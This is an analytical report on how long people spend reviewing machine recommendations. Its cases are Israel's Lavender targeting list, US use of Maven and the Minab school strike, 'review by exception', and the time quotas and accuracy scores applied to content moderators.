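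Human Rights Watch objects that the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, while a system of this kind creates presumptions about who may be attacked. On that view, knowing the list's error rate does not replace evidence about the individual. The Israeli military's position is similar in one respect. It says that inclusion in Lavender is never enough to make a person a target.

### Whether time was short

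Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One person could do it in 26 eight-hour shifts, and ten people in less than three days. If "dozens" a day means 60, B. spent 20 minutes a day on these checks. These figures are illustrative, since 37,000 is the peak number of people marked, not the number checked or attacked.

The next table shows how much time longer checks would have taken. The longer times are invented for comparison, and the last column assumes that each person spends eight hours a day only on checks.

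| Time per person | Hours for 37,000 people | Staff needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 77 |
| 4 hours | 148,000 | 617 |

Abraham does not report how long the old process of incrimination took. If it took hours, applying it to the whole list would have needed hundreds of trained people, and time was scarce. But that scarcity does not explain a check of 20 seconds, because thirteen people could have spent five minutes on every name within a month. Five minutes might be long enough to compare the voice on a phone with an earlier recording.

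One intelligence source defended the short checks on other grounds. He said an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He also said that in war there is no time to incriminate every target. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that the army had time but chose not to spend it on junior targets.

B. also described pressure from his superiors, who kept shouting for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the officers lowered the threshold. A stricter check would have taken more time and left the army with even fewer targets. But C., another of the six, said that after any abandoned strike there were another 36,000 people waiting. Both accounts may be right if the list was always long but only some of the people on it were at home and above the threshold on a given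 day.

Testimony to a different journalist suggests that the army did find staff for junior targets. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews that Yaniv Kubovich conducted for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. A veteran called A. (not necessarily the A. in Abraham's article) said that reservists with no intelligence background searched for the least important targets in the Targeting Directorate, and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified as Hamas. If so, the army was using spare staff to find more people to attack rather than to check the targets it already had.

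### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. The fullest reply is on a web page that the IDF (2024) last updated on 19 October 2026, where they call two claims "completely false": that AI systems choose targets autonomously, and that the army uses them to strike targets unlawfully. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under the procedure they describe:

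1. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target. The analyst may use software but cannot rely on it alone.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's identification.
3. An operational commander, who is not one of the people who identified the target, decides whether to strike after considering intelligence, legal, humanitarian and other advice.
4. Each strike gets its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, and commanders may not approve strikes by category.

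In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF added that analysts must examine each case independently to verify that the target meets the legal definition and the army's additional restrictions. It also rejected outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If these rules were in force in October 2023, they would contradict the sources' claim that checking that the target was a man was the official protocol for junior targets, and an officer who approved someone on that basis would have broken them. However, the IDF first published the page in June 2024, and it doesn't include the procedure's text or the date of the version it describes. According to the page, the Intelligence Directorate revises the procedure as needed. The sources also described a special approval given during the first weeks of the war, which could have overridden an ordinary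 procedure.

Written rules also can't show what officers did. The hiring manager in the ICO's example was trained to review every score and still only glanced at the red ones. The IDF's page gives no review times and no count of the suggestions its analysts rejected. Either would be better evidence of what officers did.

B. said that if a name came up in the automated mechanism and he confirmed that it belonged to a man, there was permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of civilian harm. This differs from the required steps. Under those, B. might have been giving the second approval after an analyst had examined the file, and a 20-second sign-off could be normal. His account and the IDF's can't both be true of the same target, but they could both be true of different ones, for instance if analysts examined senior commanders individually.

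More recently, the military has argued that its critics saw too little of the process. According to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), it says intelligence staff were often involved only at the start of planning and may have mistaken a provisional estimate for the commander's final decision. This is a reasonable objection to claims about how many civilian deaths a commander accepted, but it is weaker against B.'s statement, which concerns the stage he carried out himself. A commander at a later stage could still have questioned whether the target was a fighter, but would have needed information that B. had not collected.

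The IDF's description of the software is harder to accept than its description of the rules. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. Human Rights Watch, however, cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or another system built on the same technology. The officer also insisted that people make the decisions. An article archived in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 statement in which the IDF acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

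Human Rights Watch could not settle the main dispute either. It was unable to document when and where the army used these tools or how far officers combined them with other intelligence, and it could not fully determine which data raise a person's rating. It did confirm that the military has a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", but no other technical details. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, similarly wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

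### How much the testimony can support

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one person. Several of Abraham's sources said that officers checked only that the target was a man and did not have to examine the raw intelligence, so these claims are better supported. They also matter more, because they explain why a longer check would have made little difference.

Later retellings blurred this distinction. In the same month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* described the 20 seconds as the time intelligence officers, in the plural, took to sign off on strikes. B. had spoken for himself, about checking the person's sex, which came before the assessment of civilian harm. Readers who saw only the later version could easily think the whole decision took 20 seconds.

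B.'s statements are not perfectly consistent. He said elsewhere in the interview that an officer had to verify a target for "just a few seconds". He also said that officers did not go one by one through the people whose houses the air force bombed, but put everything into automated systems. He may have meant that the tracking of people at home was automated, not the check on who they were. If he meant it literally, some targets had no individual review, and 20 seconds overstates the average.

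The dates are also hard to reconcile. The sources put the general approval about two weeks into the war. But another officer, E., said in Abraham's article that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Another source said that tracking expanded to everyone marked by Lavender a few weeks later, as Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Six people working in different rooms might well remember the order of events differently, but the discrepancies mean that outsiders cannot say how long the 20-second routine lasted or how many people went through it.

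One reason to believe B. is that the statement makes him look bad and could get him into trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026) quotes another insider explaining his anonymity: "Israel will put me in jail." But the statement can also work as an excuse, because saying that he only checked for a male voice, on instructions, puts most of the responsibility on his superiors and the machine. B. remarked that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made things easier. He also told Abraham that he agreed to be interviewed partly because he thought that killing so many Palestinians would make Israelis less safe in the long run. But he defended the system's statistical approach in the same interview, so he was not simply hostile to it.

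Anonymity makes these motives hard to weigh. Abraham may know B.'s rank and unit, but readers cannot check whether B. was in a position to know what other officers did. They also cannot ask him when the 20 seconds began.

*NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, adds interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. According to a Czech review, Volný's *Když se lidský život změní v číslo*, interviewees said that they accepted Lavender's results almost automatically, though they knew it was not fully reliable. A person had to confirm each target, but this was often a formality. This closely matches B.'s description.

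The film is not independent confirmation, however. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that +972, Local Call and the Guardian had already published much of the material, and that Abraham wrote many of those articles. Some of the film's 24 interviewees may be among the original six. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the interviewees cover different subjects, so their number adds less weight than it seems to. It mentions one who describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. It also criticises the film for showing no independent verification and giving the IDF no chance to respond. According to GreatReporter, the film-makers say they compared testimony with classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people, including senior commanders.

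The strongest support for Abraham's sources concerns a different claim, that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. GreatReporter describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, that traced this to an order issued at 1pm on 7 October. The order allowed mid-ranking officers to approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges such thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. The investigation makes Abraham's sources more credible as a group, but it does not confirm how long B. spent on a check.

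### Records that would settle the dispute

Computer logs would be the most direct evidence, if the software kept them. They could show when an officer opened a name, which intelligence files the officer read and when the officer approved the target. If the IDF is right, the logs for junior targets should show analysts opening the underlying intelligence and recording a reason in each case. If B. is right, they should show officers opening little more than a voice recording, then approving the target within a minute.

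The army could also release the order that allowed general use of Lavender's lists, the procedure in force that month, and the report on the sample. The report should give the number of people examined, the threshold at the time and the definition of a correct result. A history of later changes to the threshold would show how far the sample's findings still applied.

Rejections might settle the question fastest, even without timings. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, the chance that 60 randomly chosen men include no mistakes is about 0.2%. An independent examiner checking 60 men in a day would almost always find someone to reject, whereas an officer listening only for male voices would approve them all. Records of analysts regularly rejecting men and giving reasons would be strong evidence for the IDF's account. If nearly all the rejections are women, B. described the check accurately,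 however long it took him.

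## Estimating review time from strike counts and staff numbers

Armies rarely release logs of their targeting reviews, but they often announce how many targets they have struck. Outsiders can combine that count with a guess about staffing to estimate how much time reviewers had for each target:

average review time available = reviewers on duty × hours × share of time spent reviewing ÷ items reviewed.

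| Term | What it should count | Who knows it | Usual mistake, and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on duty | People making this particular check at any one moment | The army, which seldom publishes it | Counting everyone on the roster makes the time too long |
| Hours | All the time in which they reviewed these items | The army | Counting only the days of bombing leaves out earlier preparation and makes the time too short |
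| Share of time spent reviewing | What remains after briefings, meals and other duties | Often nobody, unless software logs it | Assuming 100% makes the time too long |
| Items reviewed | Everything the reviewers examined, including what they rejected | The army | Counting only strikes makes the time too long |

If two people must check every item, the formula gives the time they have between them.

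Because the formula multiplies and divides, errors can compound. If the number of reviewers, the share of time and the number of items could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of eight. Errors can also cancel out, for example when the estimates of reviewers and items are both twice the true number.

This estimate is the most time reviewers could have spent per recommendation on average. They may have spent far less, as B. did on the Lavender list, so the estimate is useful evidence of rubber-stamping only if the time is very short and the inputs are right.

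### Ten lawyers and 3,600 targets

In *Expedient or Reckless?* (April 2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott used strike counts to examine the first days of Israel's bombing of Gaza. The Israeli Air Force said it had dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets in 100 hours, which is 36 targets an hour. Elliott estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time to review them, a figure he considered generous. He started from a statement by Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic, that 50 was "close" to the maximum number working in rotation for the command in charge of the war. He then assumed that some had not yet been mobilised, others had different duties, and the rest worked 12-hour shifts.

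Elliott did not convert this into minutes per target. Ten lawyers working for 100 hours have 60,000 minutes between them, or nearly 17 minutes for each of the 3,600 targets. The table shows how the minutes per target change with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| Elliott's figures | 16.7 |
| 25 lawyers on duty (half of Mimran's 50) | 41.7 |
| 5 lawyers on duty | 8.3 |
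| 10 lawyers who spend half their time on reviews | 8.3 |
| 10 lawyers who also review 3,600 targets that the air force never strikes | 8.3 |
| 5 lawyers, half their time, 7,200 targets | 2.1 |

Even the estimate in the last row is six times B.'s 20 seconds. But Elliott was estimating time for legal review, a different stage from B.'s check, so neither figure confirms or contradicts the other.

Elliott thought it implausible that so few lawyers could sustain diligent review at 36 targets an hour, and concluded that the army had "obviously" skipped important steps. The arithmetic establishes that only if a diligent legal review takes longer than the lawyers had, and Elliott did not say how long one takes. At Brysbaert's average reading rate for English, a lawyer could read about 4,000 words in 17 minutes, with no time left to study images or ask questions. That might be plenty for a rocket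 launch site the army had examined many times, but far too little for an apartment block it had just identified. Elliott accepted that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war, but argued that it still needed a current estimate of civilian harm for each.

Elliott also had reasons for doubt that do not depend on review time. He questioned whether anyone could make dispassionate legal judgements amid national trauma and fury. He also worried about Mimran's description of Fire Factory, software that combines developing a target with working out how to attack it. Elliott wanted a firm separation between the staff who identify targets and those who plan strikes.

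A reader called Cox, who wrote that he had spent the last seven of his 22 years in the military as a lawyer, objected in the comments. He said that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that reviewing every file is often impossible in a large war. He said commanders and their staff learn the law and can apply it themselves, and he thought a lawyer had done well if they knew when to ask for help. But he also said that in thousands of reviews he had often noticed problems a non-specialist would have missed, and had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. His experience suggests that skipping legal review can put civilians at risk.

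Cox's point changes the calculation. If lawyers reviewed only a quarter of the 3,600 targets, they had over an hour for each one they reviewed, and the other 2,700 got no legal review. The average over all the targets would still be 17 minutes.

Cox also objected that Elliott was accusing an army of serious crimes on the basis of unnamed sources whose reliability he could not assess. Elliott replied that he trusted the news outlets' methods and that the Israeli military's statements agreed with many of their factual claims. He added that Israel cites legal review as evidence that its air strikes are lawful, so outsiders are entitled to ask how thorough that review was. He thought most of the first week's targets were not urgent, and that the army should have reviewed them more strictly than usual because people were so angry.

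Elliott also quoted Todd Huntley, another experienced military lawyer, who believes that lawyers must attend planning meetings because they can't understand a strike well enough if they join moments before it. Lawyers who attend these meetings may discuss dozens of targets in a single one. Their contribution would be real, but it would be hard to tell how many minutes they spent on each target.

### Maven and the shrinking targeting team

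The Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets for American commanders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using it in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), it was in training exercises that the unit matched the 2003 team's efficiency.

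If output was the same, staff time per target fell by 99%, but review time may have fallen by less. Many of the 2,000 may have spent their days copying coordinates between systems, preparing slides or telephoning other units. If checking targets took up 1% of their combined time, it occupied the equivalent of 20 people working full-time, and the new team could match that only by doing nothing else. If checking took up a quarter of 1%, the new team could match it in a quarter of its time. Both possibilities are consistent with the staff numbers.

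Changes in output can be more informative. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards. If the same reviewers had to check all of the additional targets, the time available for each fell by 80%, however many reviewers there were, because their number cancels out when the two estimates are compared.

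Converting these figures to minutes per target again depends on the number of reviewers. With ten people reviewing around the clock, the average would fall from 14 minutes to under three. With 100 people, it would fall from nearly two and a half hours to 29 minutes. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, but they did many different jobs, so the total is not much help in estimating how many reviewed targets. Reviewers may also never have seen many of the 5,000 targets, since the figure describes what the system could process and not what people approved.

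Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen. He had little information about why the machine had picked them. As with B. and the male voices, more time would not have helped much unless he also had something to check. Manson does not report how long the targeter took or how often he rejected a target, so the account is evidence that rubber-stamping happened but not of how common it was.

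In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle and that computers were replacing them at three. She based this on reporting from 2023 and 2024. She thinks outsiders can't judge whether the military vets its targets adequately unless it discloses how long each decision takes and how many sources its staff use to corroborate each target.

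### One strike every 86 seconds

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, this "leaves roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 does give about 86, but this is the average interval between strikes. It equals the time available to review each target only if one person reviewed every target in turn, without sleeping, and started only when the war began.

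With 100 reviewers on duty throughout that day, the same output would allow 2.4 hours per target. So would ten reviewers working eight hours a day for the 30 days before the attack. A general rule for any steady process makes the same point:

items in progress = output rate × time each item takes.

If each target spent 48 hours in review and 1,000 finished review every day, 2,000 would be in review at any moment. A thousand strikes a day is compatible with a review of 86 seconds or of two days, depending on how many targets the staff review at once.

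Manson put the total at about 12,000 targets roughly 40 days into the campaign, an average of 300 a day. At that rate, the method that produced 86 seconds gives nearly five minutes per decision, but the increase does not mean that reviewers became more careful. Later targets may even have received less scrutiny if the first day's list had been prepared further in advance.

Much of the preparation for air strikes happens in advance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a US planning cycle that takes 72 hours to organise aircraft and crews. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military builds its lists of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers can scrutinise them, and that people look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

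Reviewers have less time when the target can move. The Lieber Institute's article gives the example of enemy artillery detected 50 kilometres away. A rocket takes about a minute to reach it, and the crew has at best another minute or two to validate the detection, check that the airspace is clear, get approval and send the order before the enemy moves. Extra reviewers can't lengthen that window, but they can keep one person from having to handle several such targets at once. A building doesn't move, so commanders can usually choose how long to spend reviewing it.

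The evidence that the Iran campaign was rushed comes from reporting on how targets were prepared, not from dividing the day by the number of strikes. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said the demand for an overwhelming first attack compressed the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists, including assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation, took staff hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

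The effect on review depends on how the staff used the time they saved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that people will always make the final decisions. If the software only collects files faster, analysts could spend the saved hours reading them. But if commanders use those hours to add targets, each target may get the same amount of attention as before, or less.

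### The school in Minab

On the first day of the attack, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The strike is an important test case for review time because the US military had years to notice that the building's use had changed.

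Satellite images show that workers had separated the school from the base with walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The main database still classified the site as a military facility in 2026.

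Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had reached a preliminary finding in March that officers created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images. The sources thought reviewers had probably looked at the site in the day or two before the strike. But without comparing old and new images, those reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the classification.

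More time spent on the same outdated file would probably not have saved the school, but an internet search or a recent satellite photograph might have done so within minutes. Counting all the years the site spent on the list would give a very high estimate of review time, even though the staff never checked the file against current information.

Later reporting makes it harder to treat Minab as a purely human error. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials in the investigation said that some personnel relied too much on the system and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If they are right, reviewers relied on the software for a check it was not making. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws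 in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

They also said that the rushed schedule contributed. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and the team at the command that carried out the strike went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed Minab. Their checks normally include mapping the civilian surroundings, which could have revealed the school, though the officials were unsure this would have been enough. The mistake had gone uncorrected through years of slower preparation, and the rush and the staff cuts removed some of the last chances to catch it.

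The only official finding since then came in September 2026, when United Nations investigators said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". That legal test concerns which checks were possible, so review time matters only as evidence of whether anyone made them.

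The Pentagon has not released its own report. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months by October 2026, but senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. The report may show how long reviewers spent on the Minab file and what they opened, but until it is released, any figure for the review time is a guess.

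### Review by exception

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. These checks could prevent another such strike, but they could also encourage staff to look only at the targets the software flags, known as review by exception.

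American doctrine now allows for something close to this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine says that a person currently initiates each action, but it envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. US policy still requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

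Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says that it will support automation and machine learning and let British forces act faster than their adversaries. In a hypothetical example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat, a step that could be timed. In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* concluded that the project's success will depend partly on trust and on how well the armed forces align their organisations and technology.

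Review by exception can make review times look excellent. Suppose a system produces 5,000 recommendations a day and refers 2% of them to a person. Ten reviewers working eight hours each would have 48 minutes for each of the 100 referred items. An outsider who divided the reviewers' total time by all 5,000 recommendations would get 58 seconds, which is not the review time of any item. The median across all 5,000 would be zero, because nobody would have looked at the other 4,900.

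Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the system refers 50 of those. Perfect reviewers would reject all 50, but the other 200 would go through, and the logs would contain no suspiciously short reviews. The safety of this arrangement depends mainly on whether the system refers the right cases. A rule that refers only incomplete files, for example, could easily miss a site like Minab, where the problem was an uncorrected classification.

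Monitoring raises a similar problem. If one person can stop any of 20 simultaneous actions within a minute, the capacity formula gives an average of three seconds for each. But a log that records only interventions will look the same whether the person studied all 20 or none. Outsiders would learn more from the share of recommendations that the system refers to people, and from the error rate in a carefully checked sample of the rest.

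## Output quotas in content moderation and code review

Social media companies rely on review by exception. TikTok took down 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, and its software removed 96.7% of them before a moderator saw them, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026). TikTok says the software acts alone only when it is highly confident that a video breaks the rules. Moderators get the ambiguous cases, such as a bottle that could hold either kombucha or alcohol.

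Moderators also review posts that users report. *OSH implications of online content*, a paper from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes reviewers who use set guidelines to decide whether posts flagged by users or automated systems can stay online. Published accounts of moderators' targets rarely separate users' reports from machine recommendations.

### How an employer sets the pace

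Perrigo (2022) gives the most detailed account of such a target in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, a TIME investigation. He interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees of Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, and read hundreds of pages of company documents.

A moderator whom Perrigo calls Idris logged in to software that Facebook designed. A clock started when he looked at his first post, which he had to either leave up or take down. Every week, managers compared his average time per post, called average handling time, with a target of 50 seconds. Moderators who were too slow risked a reprimand, then removal from Facebook work for retraining, and Idris believed he could eventually lose his job.

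Employees said the target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. A target that changes with staffing can't be an estimate of how long a proper check takes.

At 50 seconds per post, eight hours of work comes to 576 posts. In 2018 Ellen Silver, a Facebook vice president, wrote that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". That could be literally true of a moderator with a target for average time, but such a target has much the same effect as a daily quota. A spokesman for Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Perrigo that it asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Sama did not answer questions about its targets. Idris thought Sama's managers applied the pressure themselves because they worried about disappointing Facebook.

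### Figures from moderators, lawyers and researchers

Two other accounts from Kenya fall within the range that Perrigo's sources gave. One moderator told Coda Story that he had 60 to 70 seconds per decision, and another told the NZ Herald that he had to watch a new video about every 55 seconds. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the dispute between Meta and its Kenyan moderators was still ongoing in November 2026.

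The evidence on TikTok is more mixed. Candie Frazier, who moderated its videos for a contractor, sued the company in December 2021, and the South China Morning Post quoted her lawyers' description of the time limit. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed moderators in Colombia. After TikTok announced job cuts in London in August 2025, Wootton-Cane spoke to moderators there for *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) summarises academic research on moderators' working conditions in India.

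| Workplace | Reported target or limit | Type of source | Average time implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok contractor, United States, 2021 | No more than 25 seconds per video | Allegation in a lawsuit | 25 s or less |
| Facebook contractor, Kenya, 2022 | Average of 50 seconds per post | Interviews and company documents | 50 s |
| TikTok, Colombia, 2022 | 900 videos a day | One moderator's account | 28 s over seven working hours |
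| Moderators in India, 2025 | About 1,500 items per eight-hour shift | University research | 19 s |
| TikTok, London | 1,200 videos a day "at one point" | One moderator's account | 24 s, if she worked eight hours |

These figures are not directly comparable because they may time different parts of the work. The Colombian moderator said he had about 15 seconds to view each video. At that speed, 900 videos would take under four hours, but he worked seven. The 15 seconds may cover only viewing, with the rest of his time spent choosing a rule and recording the decision.

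Frazier's allegations are also hard to fit together. Her lawyers said that moderators watched hundreds of videos in a 12-hour shift with an hour and a half of breaks, but at 25 seconds each, one after another, a moderator would get through at least 1,512. They also said that moderators viewed three to ten videos at once. If those videos shared one 25-second window, each got 2.5 to 8.3 seconds of attention on average. These figures come from one side's complaint and need company logs to confirm them.

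TikTok called the London moderators' legal claims "baseless", but the statement Wootton-Cane quotes is about the reorganisation and does not mention the daily target.

### What a quota proves

A handling-time target is good evidence of what an employer wanted and how it treated people who fell short. If most moderators met the target, it also caps their average time per post, though they may have spent much longer on some posts than on others.

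Suppose a moderator has to average 30 seconds per post over an eight-hour shift, which makes 960 posts. Nine in ten are easy, such as obvious spam or harmless holiday photos, and she decides each in 10 seconds. The 864 easy posts take her 2 hours 24 minutes, leaving three and a half minutes for each of the 96 hard ones. A colleague who spends 30 seconds on every post has the same average, but he spends longer than necessary on the easy posts and only a seventh as long as she does on each hard one.

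Moderators have more time for each hard post when more easy ones come with it. With *k* easy posts for each hard one, a moderator can spend 30 + 20*k* seconds on each hard post.

| Easy posts for each hard one | Time available for each hard post |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3 min 30 s |
| 4 | 1 min 50 s |
| 1 | 50 s |
| 0 | 30 s |

The same quota becomes tighter as software improves. When Wootton-Cane wrote, TikTok put the automated share of its removals at 91%. Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the share was over 97% by the second quarter of 2026. If the software mostly takes over the obvious cases, moderators lose the easy posts that used to leave them more time for hard ones. An employer that kept the target at 30 seconds would be cutting the time for each hard post without announcing any change.

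Frazier's lawyers alleged a limit of 25 seconds on every post. Such a limit is stricter than an average because a moderator can't use time saved on spam to review a difficult video for longer. The case-mix defence would therefore not work under this limit.

Moderators may also not spend the saved time on the posts that need it. The University of Queensland reports that moderators in India often prioritise the items that take the least time, which can leave harmful posts online and get harmless ones removed. A quota encourages this because a hard post takes longer than an easy one but counts the same.

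Employers can also shorten the check itself. Facebook's guidelines told moderators to pass a video after watching the first 15 seconds if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's software had flagged a particular point in it. Meta said the rule was meant to stop people wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break any policy. The rule makes sense for most videos, but a moderator who follows it will miss a threat made in the second minute. The check for male voices in Gaza was similarly limited in what it could find.

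Perrigo says the rule might explain delays such as Facebook's in removing a two-hour video in Amharic whose speaker called people married to members of two other Ethiopian ethnic groups traitors. Facebook took at least three months to remove the video after an Ethiopian group said it had reported it. Perrigo doesn't show that a moderator stopped watching the video after 15 seconds, and the rule would not have applied if the group's report had pointed to a particular passage.

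Software that tracks activity can also mislead. London moderators told Wootton-Cane that TikTok penalised them if they did not move the mouse or interact with the screen within fixed time limits. Someone watching a long video closely could therefore look less active than someone clicking through short ones. Friedrichs's *Content-Moderation für TikTok*, a German television investigation of a contractor in Lisbon, includes hidden-camera footage of a moderator asleep on a night shift while the videos he was supposed to check kept playing. A log of how long those videos played would have shown an acceptable review time. The contractor replied that systematically reviewing content at an accelerated pace did not reflect its operating guidelines.

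### The accuracy score

Employers judge moderators on accuracy as well as speed. At Sama, a senior "quality analyst" reviewed some posts a second time, and moderators had to agree with the analyst on at least 84% of them. When the two disagreed, the analyst's decision was final. When both thought a post should come down, the moderator also had to give the same reason as the analyst. According to the Miami Herald, Frazier's complaint put the accuracy requirement at TikTok at 80%.

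These accuracy scores give workers a reason not to rush. One Sama employee refused to blur disturbing images or view them in black and white because he might misjudge them and be marked down. Newton found that managers at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix could dismiss people for a handful of errors a week. An employer that enforced accuracy strictly could therefore get careful work despite a short time target.

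One problem with the score is that it varies by chance. If an analyst checks 50 decisions a week from a moderator who agrees with analysts 90% of the time over the long run, the moderator will score below 84% in about 6% of weeks, or three weeks a year.

The score can also reward not looking. Imagine a queue of user reports in which the analysts would leave 85% of the posts up. A moderator who leaves everything up without reading it agrees with them 85% of the time and passes. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

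kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The moderator who never removes anything agrees with the analysts 85% of the time but gets a kappa of zero, because chance alone would produce all of that agreement. A moderator with the same agreement rate who removes 15% of posts, as the analysts do, gets about 0.41.

Even a moderator who reads everything has an incentive to guess what the analyst will decide. Suppose she speaks a dialect that the analyst doesn't, and is 90% sure that a phrase is a threat. If she expects the analyst to see it as harmless, she protects her bonus by leaving it up. Analysts at Sama were usually former moderators who knew the policies well, so their judgement was probably better on average. But the score measures agreement with them, so it goes down when the moderator is right and the analyst is wrong. A company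 that mainly wants consistent decisions may accept this. The score is a poor way to detect rubber-stamping, though, because a moderator can get better at predicting the analyst without getting better at judging posts.

### Published error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints, along with indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. They must also publish the median turnaround time for complaints, but they do not have to publish how long moderators spend on each post.

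TikTok restored 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed worldwide in early 2026, or about 5%, according to figures it publishes separately from its reports under the Act. Software made 178 million of those removals, so people made at most about 6 million. At least 2.8 million of the reversals therefore corrected the software, and the 5% can't be read as moderators' error rate. It also leaves out wrongly removed videos that were not restored and harmful videos that moderators wrongly left up.

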